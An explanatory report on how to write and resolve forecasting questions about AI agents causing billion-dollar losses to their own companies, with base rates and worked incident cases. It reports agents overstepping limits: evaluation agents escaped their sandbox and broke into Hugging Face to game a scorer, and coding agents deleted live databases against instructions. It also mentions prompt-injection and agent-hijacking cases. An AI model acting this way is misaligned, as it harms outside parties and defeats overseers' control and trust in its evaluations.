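# Resolution criteria and base rates for forecasting AI-caused corporate incidents

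## The forecasting question and its seven conditions

A forecasting question is a question about the future, written so that someone can settle it after a stated date. People write such questions about elections, wars and interest rates, and lately about accidents with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model or similar model set up to execute commands or code, so it can alter a database or release software, while a plain chatbot can only write about doing so. This section concerns accidents in which an agent that a company runs for its own purposes seriously harms that company.

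### Questions, criteria and resolvers

A forecaster answers with a probability, because words like "unlikely" are too vague. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a business textbook, describes seminars in which executives put numbers on such words. One executive might take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 30 percent and another less than 5 percent, and neither would notice they disagreed.

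Defining the event needs as much care as forecasting the answer. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a question ends in yes or no. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasters, they consist of the exact event, the source that will measure it and the date the question closes. The instructions to the forecasting model include a warning that a forecast of the wrong quantity gets no credit, however good the reasoning.

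A question's title is a poor guide to its criteria. On Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events, the title merely describes the market and the rules decide the outcome, as Polymarket's *How are markets clarified* explains. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, describes a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power in Iran. Under its rules, it was enough that something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour would arguably count, though nobody would think his rule had ended.

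The resolver is the person, committee or program that applies the criteria and declares the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a resolver from AI agents. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each of 1,499 questions, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert checked a random 100 of the questions and found four mistakes, which puts the estimated error rate at about 5%. Two of the four were questions that the program should have annulled, or declared void, because the permitted sources did not contain the answer. Questions written by people sometimes have to be annulled too. Metaculus, a well-established forecasting site, has annulled about 8% of its questions.

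A common way to score a forecast once the question resolves is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives this as the reason his forecasting tournament used the Brier score. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes. When an incident falls on the border of a definition, the resolver's reading of one word can therefore change the score sixteenfold, however much research the forecaster has done into AI agents.

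### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a test that catches many such problems in advance. Imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. A question passes the test if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without first asking what one of its words means. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) recommended the test for any quantity to which an expert is about to assign probabilities. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein had presented the paper at a conference in 1972, and Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

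Their example is the price of wheat in 1974. The clairvoyant cannot give it without knowing the quantity and kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buyer's or the seller's price. The closing price of durum wheat in Chicago on 30 June 1975 passes the test because only one number fits.

SmartOrg describes the clairvoyant as an imaginary person who can answer any factual question but has no particular expertise or analytical skill. Asked about a company's production costs in some future year, the clairvoyant could read a figure from that year's annual report but could not decide whether to include depreciation, so the question writer has to decide that. SmartOrg calls the test surprisingly difficult to pass and adds that the problem gets worse when comparing estimates from several people, who may each have had a different quantity in mind.

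Even a clairvoyant who had seen everything that happened in 2026 could not resolve the question from its title, "Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?" The title leaves unclear how big a major company is, how much damage is serious, and whether damage "from" an agent includes a mistake by an employee who followed the agent's advice. Titles are usually too vague to resolve a question, so the criteria underneath have to settle these points.

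But Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that leave no room for dispute tend to be about small things, while policymakers care about large ones, such as the stability of the Eurozone. Spanish bond yields are easy to check but tell us little about the Eurozone. He suggests asking clusters of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. By that standard, a single question about one kind of accident in one year is a narrow indicator of how dangerous AI agents are to the companies that run them. It can still be a good question, as long as nobody treats its answer as the answer to the larger one.

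### Base rates and reference classes

Once the event is defined, the forecaster needs a base rate to start from. A base rate is how often events of a kind have happened per unit of time or exposure, where exposure is the amount of activity in which such an event could have occurred. Two accidents among 100 companies over four years make a base rate of one per 200 company-years, but two among 1,000 companies over the same period make one per 2,000. A list of accidents alone therefore does not yield a probability.

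The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Choosing one is difficult because any case belongs to many classes. To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, one could use the record of all aircraft, of that model, or of the planes its airline has flown in the last ten years, and each would give a different rate.

Forecasting questions show how much the choice of reference class can matter. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved yes, as did 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated. Tetlock put the split in the latest year of his tournament at about 70 to 30 in favor of the status quo. A forecaster who knew only that a question came from a source of this kind might reasonably start near 30%. But Bosse and colleagues also noticed that the answer is almost always no when a question asks whether a large institution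 will carry out an announced intention within three months. A question about an EU policy deadline belongs to that group as well as to forecasting questions in general, so 30% is a bad starting estimate for it.

A base rate for accidents with AI agents could be estimated from all companies above a certain size, from companies that let agents act on live systems, or from large computer failures of any cause. Companies that let agents act on live systems are the closest match, but their record is short. Large computer failures have a longer record, but most of it predates such agents.

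### The Manifold question

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on a play currency called mana. Users can post questions there, others bet on YES or NO, and the market price serves as a running estimate of the probability. The person who posted the question normally resolves it. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, at one point priced at 21%, ends in yes only if all seven of the following conditions hold:

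1. The incident occurs in 2026.
2. The company was worth more than $10 billion before the incident, going by its share price if it is public and by its latest funding round if it is private.
3. An AI agent did the damage, people inside the company had switched that agent on deliberately, and they did not mean it to harm the company.
4. The damage came directly from an action of the agent and not from an action of a human.
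5. The damage has a clear, objective monetary value of more than $1 billion, or the company goes bankrupt, or its market value falls by at least half.
6. The incident described in condition 3 was clearly the primary cause of the loss described in condition 5.
7. The agent is a large language model or similar AI model configured so that it can execute commands or code.

The question's creator illustrates condition 3 with an example in which a company sets up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to respond to customer service questions, and it irrecoverably deletes an important database. An incident can count whether the agent is a public product or something the company built for itself. It can also count however faithfully the agent followed its instructions, as long as nobody intended those instructions to do harm. An incident is excluded if someone deployed the agent to cause damage,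 whether that person was a disgruntled employee or an outside hacker.

Condition 5 can be met in any of three ways. One is a fall in market value, which the creator measures, unusually, from the company's lowest value in 2026 before the incident. A company whose value had ranged from $40 billion to $60 billion earlier in the year would have to drop to $20 billion or less. If it was worth $50 billion the day before the incident, it would have to lose at least 60% of its value.

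The creator requires each condition to be supported by a preponderance of the evidence, the civil law standard that a claim is more likely true than not. Evidence counts only if someone posts it in the comments before the market closes on December 31. The examples illustrate the conditions but do not limit them. The creator has promised not to trade, has ruled out AI-written clarifications to the description, and will resolve the question at their own discretion. Under Manifold's rules, moderators may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong by the criteria, but they leave a debatable resolution alone if it is defensible.

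### How the fourth condition came about

The original list did not include condition 4. A trader who had bought 100 mana of NO asked in the comments what would happen if Claude Code introduced a bug that cost a billion dollars. This was hard to answer because an agent that writes faulty code has arguably inflicted the resulting damage, but somebody at the company usually had the chance to look at the code before it went live and could just as well be blamed.

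The creator replied that a new point 4 settled the matter. Under it, buggy code written by an agent counts if the agent deploys it on its own, but not if a human approves or deploys it. Harmful actions that a human takes because an agent suggested them do not count either. A commenter, Terminator2, accepted the change and said it excluded most of the real-world near-misses they had been picturing.

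Changes of this kind are ordinary practice. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that turn out to be too vague, and Polymarket may add "Additional context" to its rules after trading has begun, though only in rare cases. But after this change, a billion-dollar loss caused by buggy code no longer counted. A forecaster who had considered that a likely path to yes now had good reason to lower the estimate, although nothing had happened in the world between the two versions, and the trader's own bet on NO became safer.

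### One invented incident

Suppose that in June 2026 a publicly traded freight company worth $30 billion assigns an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer records. The agent is a language model with access to the company's command line. It deletes the live booking database and the backups without consulting anyone, and the company's accounts later show a loss of $1.4 billion, nearly all of it from refunds and canceled contracts caused by the deletion. This incident meets all seven conditions, so the question resolves yes.

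If the agent could instead only make suggestions, and an administrator typed in the deletion command it recommended, the company would lose the same database and the same $1.4 billion. But condition 4 would fail because a human took the action that did the damage, so the answer would be no.

Failing any one of the other conditions also makes the answer no. This would happen if the deletion occurred on January 2, 2027, if the company were worth $9 billion, or if a dismissed engineer set the agent loose out of spite. The answer would also be no if the company lost $800 million and survived with most of its market value intact, if a warehouse fire in the same week accounted for most of the $1.4 billion loss, or if an ordinary clean-up script with no AI model in it deleted the database.

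## Which agents, companies and events are in scope

The invented freight company is an easy case. In real incidents, it is often unclear whether the system was an agent, what the company was worth or when the event happened, and the seven conditions do not always answer these questions.

### What counts as an agent

Researchers don't agree on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure them, starts from five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time. A system can have more or less of each, which is fine for research but leaves a resolver without a cut-off for deciding whether a system counts as an agent.

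Condition 7 of the Manifold question needs no such scale because it covers any large language model or similar model that can execute commands or code. The ability to execute commands is easy to check, since a company's settings and logs normally show what a model had permission to run. Another user's Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, instead requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model". Its creator rules out ordinary software bugs and narrow models such as speech recognition, but gives examples rather than a dividing line, so even a clairvoyant could not tell whether a model was sufficiently advanced.

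The two tests give different results for a chatbot that only talks. In Manifold's $1 billion question, a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves would count. Under condition 7, the same chatbot is not an agent, however much harm its advice does. NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It described an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for "discretionary actions", and did not want general comments on chatbots that do not act autonomously.

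But many chatbots now come with tools. Suppose a customer service bot that can issue refunds wrongly tells a million customers that the company owes them compensation, and the courts make the company pay. The bot meets condition 7 because it could execute commands, but it did the damage through its messages. Whether the incident counts then depends on whether sending a message is an action under condition 4. A question writer can exclude such cases by requiring that the damaging step be a command or a piece of code.

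A classic trading algorithm executes commands, since it sends orders to an exchange, often with nobody watching, but it fails condition 7. If it follows hand-written rules, it contains no AI model, and if it uses a small statistical model to predict prices, that model is hardly similar to a large language model. The price-predicting model might still count in a question with a broader test, such as Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers any "AI system". The OECD defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

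Robotaxis are harder to classify. The driving software may be a large neural network similar to a language model, but it produces steering and braking, which are not commands or code in the ordinary sense. *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, PPC Land's trade-press account of an OECD working paper, compares a basic autonomous vehicle to a thermostat because both can operate independently but cannot reason about goals. Condition 7 is better read as excluding a robotaxi unless a language model or a closely related model drives it.

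This choice also affects the base rate. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells security products for agents, cataloged 487 publicly disclosed events and vulnerabilities involving agents. Of these records, 44 concern autonomous physical machines that do not use generative AI, a group that includes conventional robotaxis. A real party suffered harm in 43 of those 44, which is nearly a quarter of the 184 records with any realized harm. A forecaster who counts all 184 for a question that excludes robotaxis will therefore start with too high a base rate.

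Suppose a script runs every night, sends each supplier's invoice to a language model, and pays the invoice if the model answers "pay". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* would classify this as a workflow, because the programmer has fixed the path in advance, whereas an agent directs its own process and use of tools. The system also fails the test in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which requires a language model to determine the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. Condition 7 is less clear, because the model's answer triggers a payment. On a strict reading, though, the script executes the command, and the model can't run anything by itself.

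Condition 7 is sometimes looser than the test used in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) admitted only systems that can choose their tools and reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. A model that can run only one database command per request would not qualify, but it is an agent under condition 7. The index also leaves out companies' internal tools, which the Manifold creator explicitly accepts. A resolver therefore cannot decide whether a system is in scope just by checking whether the index lists it.

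Finally, agents can start other agents. In a common design, one model divides up a task and delegates the pieces to others. NIST treats such sub-agents as parts of one system. On that view, an employee who starts the first agent has activated them all, so condition 3 can hold even though no person started the agent that deleted the database.

This works less well when the agents belong to different companies. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* describes pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that began reacting to each other, raising prices without explicit coordination. If two companies' purchasing agents bid up prices in the same way, each company would have switched on only one of the agents involved. A company whose own agent placed the ruinous orders could still meet condition 3, but it would be hard to show that its agent, rather than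 the other company's, was the primary cause.

### Why the OECD's definition of an incident is too wide

The best-known definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, which also runs a public monitor of such incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

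- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Harm to property includes financial and reputational harm to organizations, so it covers a company's losses. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a near miss.

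Two cases from 2025 show the difference between an incident and a hazard. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as an incident. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues recorded the case as a demonstration, and it is a hazard in the OECD's terms.

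The words "directly or indirectly" make the definition very broad. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains it with a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm, in the form it took, would not have happened without it. Examples are a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment, and a recruitment system that discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so the employer considers only the rest. In the medical example a human takes the last step, so it would fail condition 4.

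A broad definition is sensible for a monitor meant to help countries learn from failures, because including a trivial case does little harm compared with missing a useful one. Perset and Aranda set no minimum loss and leave each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident serious. But a question about whether any company worth over $10 billion will suffer an OECD incident in 2026 would almost certainly resolve yes. It would be enough for one employee to lose the company a few thousand dollars by trusting a chatbot's wrong answer, so a forecast on that question would give no information about large accidents.

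The PocketOS case shows how much the two standards differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a software company that mainly serves car rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. The monitor labels this an incident because the harm was real, though that justification is AI-generated. The agent plainly acted on its own, so the event resembles what the Manifold creator meant, but nothing suggests that PocketOS was worth $10 billion or lost $1 billion.

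### What the company is worth

Condition 2 requires a value of more than $10 billion "prior to the incident" but doesn't specify a date. A listed company might be worth $12 billion in January and $9 billion just before its agent goes wrong in May. A well-written question would specify the natural choice, which is the closing price on the last trading day before the damage began.

For a private company, the figure comes from the latest funding round, where the price investors pay for shares implies a value for the whole firm. Staufer and colleagues also needed company valuations, because one way a product could qualify for their index was to have a developer worth at least $1 billion. They took the figures from stock exchanges, the business database Crunchbase and the research group Epoch AI. Even a recent round can be ambiguous, because the valuation may or may not include the newly invested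 money. If investors pay $1.1 billion for newly issued shares amounting to a tenth of a company, the company is worth $11 billion with their money and $9.9 billion without it. Press reports often give the larger number, but the criteria do not specify which to use.

The latest round may also be years old, so a startup that raised money at $12 billion in 2021 still passes even if it has since shrunk, and one that raised money at $8 billion in 2023 fails even if it has since tripled in value. This rule is crude, but the resolver does not have to appraise the company.

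Some large firms, such as a family-owned manufacturer that funded its growth from profits, have never had a funding round. Read literally, condition 2 provides no valuation for them, so a strict resolver would have to answer no. It is more sensible to compare the firm with listed competitors. If those trade at 15 times their annual profit and the manufacturer earns $2 billion a year, it is worth roughly $30 billion, and the multiple would have to fall to five before the firm missed the threshold. If it earns $700 million, the estimate is $10.5 billion, which is too close to the threshold to count as proof.

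The resolver can reasonably treat a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one company, because such a subsidiary has no share price of its own and its losses normally appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. The resolver then has to apply every condition to the whole group. Otherwise, a group worth $500 billion could satisfy condition 2 while the bankruptcy of a subsidiary worth $50 million satisfied condition 5, and a minor business failure would resolve the question yes. If a subsidiary has its own listed shares, the resolver could value it separately, but then the loss has to be the subsidiary's too.

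A takeover after the incident doesn't change the answer, because condition 2 concerns the company's value before the incident. If an agent ruins a $3 billion startup in February and a $50 billion company buys what is left in March, the answer is still no. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules for bank capital, requires a bank that buys another firm to include that firm's earlier losses in its own loss history. That makes sense for estimating a bank's future risk, but it would be wrong here.

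### Whose agent and whose loss

The company that suffers the damage must also be the one that ran the agent, because Condition 3 requires "company insiders" to have activated it and the title is about a company that suffers damage. Who built the model doesn't matter. For example, PocketOS was the company running the agent, even though it used Anthropic's model through the coding tool Cursor.

Its customers were harmed too, since they lost reservations and customer records. In a larger incident, whether customers' losses count could decide the question. Suppose a software company worth $15 billion runs an agent that destroys its clients' data. The clients lose $1.2 billion in total, and the company pays them $100 million in compensation. Condition 5 refers only to "the damage", so someone could argue for yes by adding up everyone's losses. But the company itself has lost only the $100 million,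 plus whatever business it loses, so no is the better answer.

A client worth $20 billion that lost $1 billion in this accident would not count either, because its insiders did not switch on the agent. It would count if it had licensed the agent and its own staff had started it. A question about total harm from corporate agents should include losses to outsiders, but that would be a different question with a higher probability.

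### When many losses are one event

Agents can also do damage slowly. If a retailer's pricing agent undercharged by $300 on each of four million orders over five months, the retailer would lose $1.2 billion. The Manifold criteria refer to "the incident" and contain no rule for adding up losses.

Other definitions differ on whether small incidents can be added together. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question excludes cumulative damage from several incidents. Manifold's *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* adds up the losses that all Fortune 500 companies report during the year, so no individual loss has to be large.

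A workable rule for the company question is to count losses as one event if they come from the same fault in the same deployment and occur before the company has found the fault and had a reasonable chance to stop the agent. Under this rule, the retailer's orders are one event. If the retailer repairs the agent in April, losses from a different fault in June are a second event. Five unrelated agents that each lose $250 million do not add up to one incident, even if they all run on the same model.

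The base rate has to use the same unit. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They count a campaign as one record, however many victims it has, and record a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of harm. A forecaster who counted news articles or victims instead would get a much higher rate from the same events.

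### Which year the event belongs to

An incident may happen in one year and become known in another. The Basel Committee has banks record the date an event happened or first began, the date the bank became aware of it, and the date or dates the loss entered the accounts. Public disclosure can come even later.

Suppose an agent corrupts a company's stock records in November 2025. The staff notice in February 2026, the accounts show the loss that summer, and the public first learns of it from an annual report in 2027. Condition 1 uses the date the incident occurred, so the loss belongs to 2025 and the question about 2026 resolves no. Bank capital rules use the accounting date, which would put the same loss in 2026. The impersonation question requires companies to disclose their losses during 2026, so a disclosure in 2027 would be too late.

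If the agent had gone on corrupting records until June 2026, the word "occurs" would no longer settle whether the event counts. The resolver could use the date when the damage began, which is simple but would exclude an event that began earlier and did nine tenths of its damage in 2026. Or the resolver could count only the damage done during 2026 and check whether it exceeds $1 billion. This fits the question's purpose better, but it requires accounts detailed enough to divide the loss by year. The banking rules divide losses from a single event between years by when the losses enter the accounts, not by when the damage happened.

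Incidents late in the year pose a different problem, because their full cost may not be known before the market closes. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026), an analysis of financial-industry loss data, finds that significant losses can keep growing for years after the first report. If an agent wrecked a billing system on December 20, 2026, the first estimate might be $400 million and the final cost, in 2028, $1.3 billion. The incident would meet the date and size requirements, but the evidence would arrive long after the market had closed. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to accidents late in the year than to equally large ones in January.

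## Intended use, accidental release and hostile use

Condition 3 of the Manifold question requires both deliberate activation by insiders and an absence of harmful intent, but a case can meet one requirement without the other. A thief can take over an agent that the company runs deliberately, and an employee who means no harm can start an agent that the company never approved. Such cases are easier to classify if the resolver considers separately whether the company chose to run the agent and whether anyone intended harm.

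### Two questions and four combinations

The question about the company's choice is whether someone with authority there chose to run the agent in the setting where it did the damage. If so, there was intended activation. The question about harmful intent is whether a person used or steered the agent in order to cause damage, which includes theft. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Nobody used the agent to cause harm | Somebody used the agent to cause harm |
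|---|---|---|
| The company meant to run the agent there | Ordinary use goes wrong | A saboteur misuses the company's agent, or an outsider hijacks it |
| The company did not mean to run the agent there | An agent acts outside the place it was meant for, or an employee runs an unapproved agent | An outsider attacks with their own agent |

Incident records often don't distinguish malfunction from misuse. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its public monitor, attributes a break-in to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse". The event qualifies as an incident for the monitor either way, but a forecaster has to determine which it was, because the Manifold question can count a malfunction but excludes deliberate misuse.

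Ordinary use of an AI agent can go wrong. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read email, deploy code and execute commands. OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was using the agent on purpose, and nobody was trying to harm her.

A theft can belong in the same cell if the thief never touched the AI. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the Canadian company Coinkite had AI tools review the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a serious flaw, and attackers used it to steal over $100 million. The thieves obviously meant harm, but they did not use or steer the AI that reviewed the code. If the question were whether anyone involved had bad intentions,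 every failure of an AI security tool would count as hostile use. (The case has a different problem under condition 4, because overlooking a flaw is hardly an action.)

An employee's unapproved agent belongs in the bottom left cell. Suppose an accountant connects OpenClaw to the payment system to save time, without telling anyone, and it pays every supplier twice. Nobody with authority chose to run the agent there, but condition 3 still holds on a literal reading because an accountant is a company insider. The literal reading seems better, because if approval were necessary, a company could change the resolution from yes to no by announcing after the accident that its policy had never allowed the agent.

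A saboteur might instead tell a company-approved agent to delete the customer records. The Manifold criteria clearly exclude this. But a resolver should be careful with what the people involved say, because a company embarrassed by its own agent has a reason to blame a hacker, and an employee who submitted harmful code has an obvious reason to blame AI. *When AI Becomes the Suspect*, a technology blog post by Java Backend Technology, describes a cryptocurrency firm that lost money to a wallet address written into its source code. The employee who had submitted the code blamed AI, but investigators ruled that out and concluded that a human had sabotaged it.

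Outsiders can also use their own AI to attack a company. In OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), hackers used AI to generate realistic messages and impersonations, which helped them deceive Zerion employees and steal about $100,000 from the company's internal wallets. Zerion did not choose to run that AI anywhere, so the incident fails both halves of condition 3, and would do so regardless of the amount stolen.

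A hijacked agent is one that a company started for a legitimate purpose and an outsider then directed. The outsider may not need to break into the company. Li describes Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents read and answer one another's posts. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone who had it edit those posts, and so change the instructions that thousands of agents were reading. An attacker could have redirected an agent without its owner noticing.

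### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The clearest large example of an agent acting outside where it was meant to operate is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had started the agents to measure its models' hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

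The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, and that it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block such activity to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they left it, reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems.

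Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the test solutions. The break-in could not have improved the agents' results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying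 to get around.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI also harmed itself. The agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and it had to delay training runs. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services.

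The public learned whose agents they were five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At the time of the disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police but did not know which model was involved. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available one without any. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert inside OpenAI on July 19 led to an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. A resolver classifying the case on July 17 would probably have classified it as a deliberate attack by an outsider, which is in the opposite column of the grid.

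OpenAI chose to run the agents in a test environment, not on Hugging Face's servers, so by the definition above there was no intended activation where most of the damage happened. But condition 3 doesn't mention a place, and OpenAI's staff did switch the agents on deliberately. It makes sense to ignore the place in a question about how dangerous a company's own agents are, because an agent leaving its intended setting is one of the main things such a question should detect.

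OpenAI also had some warning, because one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The company opened a security incident on July 5, made repairs and then resumed the evaluations, though the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. This may matter a great deal in a lawsuit, but running an agent carelessly is not the same as intending it to attack someone. The answer would change if a manager had learned that the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue, because from then on the company would have been choosing to run them there.

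No one has shown that any person meant to harm Hugging Face. The researchers asked the agents to attack software supplied for the test. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. If it told the agents to stay within the test, they disobeyed, and if it told them to use any means available, the researchers were reckless. Neither case would show that anyone meant to harm Hugging Face.

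The agents' conduct is harder to classify. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". When another hesitated to run unauthorized code there, a fellow agent replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If employees had written these notes, a court would probably treat them as evidence of intent. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who hold that AI agents lack intentions, so the law assigns responsibility to the people or companies they act for.

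The criteria should say that only a person can have harmful intent. If an agent's own plan to break into a system were enough to make an incident hostile use, then the more deliberately an agent went against its operator's wishes, the more likely the question would be to exclude the incident. The question would therefore miss the most dangerous agents. Resolvers can apply this rule without settling whether Ayres and Balkin are right about the agents' minds.

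The incident still does not resolve as a yes. Hugging Face's losses do not count, because its own insiders did not start the agents. OpenAI's losses could count, but nobody has reported any close to the $1 billion threshold. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense. Even if OpenAI paid that in full, it would be a tenth of the threshold. If the agents had done $2 billion of damage and OpenAI had to pay for it, condition 3 would not prevent a yes.

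### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The loss exceeds $1 billion even after subtracting the funds that Binance froze, so how condition 3 is read could matter in practice.

The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI. UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, which draws on reporting by Fortune, says that many people initially assumed they had. Binance's initial report, published on November 3, revealed that an AI tool had played a part, but it was Binance's own.

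Binance's report, as Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) and other outlets relay it, gives the following sequence:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems went looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
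2. In September, someone posing as a project director offered a second engineer a job. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a company computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognize.
3. On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control over the first engineer and a third one. On the first engineer's computer they found a token that allowed them to deploy software.
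4. On October 29, they logged into the third engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first, deployed their own software and ran a script that started the theft. They had gained access to the internal service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the last step took four minutes, in which the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

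The June download resembles the case of the accountant's unapproved agent. According to UNN, the engineer followed an online advertisement instead of using the company's normal channels. But the malware in the installer caused the harm, and nothing suggests that the coding tool the engineer wanted did any damage.

### What the AI tool did

Binance has not explained what its internal tool was. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that the company's report does not specify how the attackers used it to take over the engineers' laptops. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, which could mean several things, and news accounts differ. The Block writes that the attackers gained control of the engineers' devices, while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* writes that they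 took over the engineers' wallets by exploiting a flaw in the tool. The passages that ITPro quotes from Binance don't mention a flaw. The National reports that Binance later rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which suggests that it saw a weakness somewhere in them.

At least three explanations fit these facts. The tool may have been an agent with permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, and the attackers told it to let them in. It may have been a chatbot that searched internal documents and gave the attackers a password, which they then used themselves. Or the attackers may have broken into the server that the tool ran on, in which case the language model played no part and any other program with the same access would have served them as well.

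Only the first explanation clearly involves a hijacked agent. The chatbot would probably fail condition 7 because it could not execute commands, and condition 4 because humans used the password. In the third explanation, an AI product was involved but no AI agent acted. Someone arguing for yes would have to show that the first explanation is more likely than the others, and Binance's published account doesn't show that.

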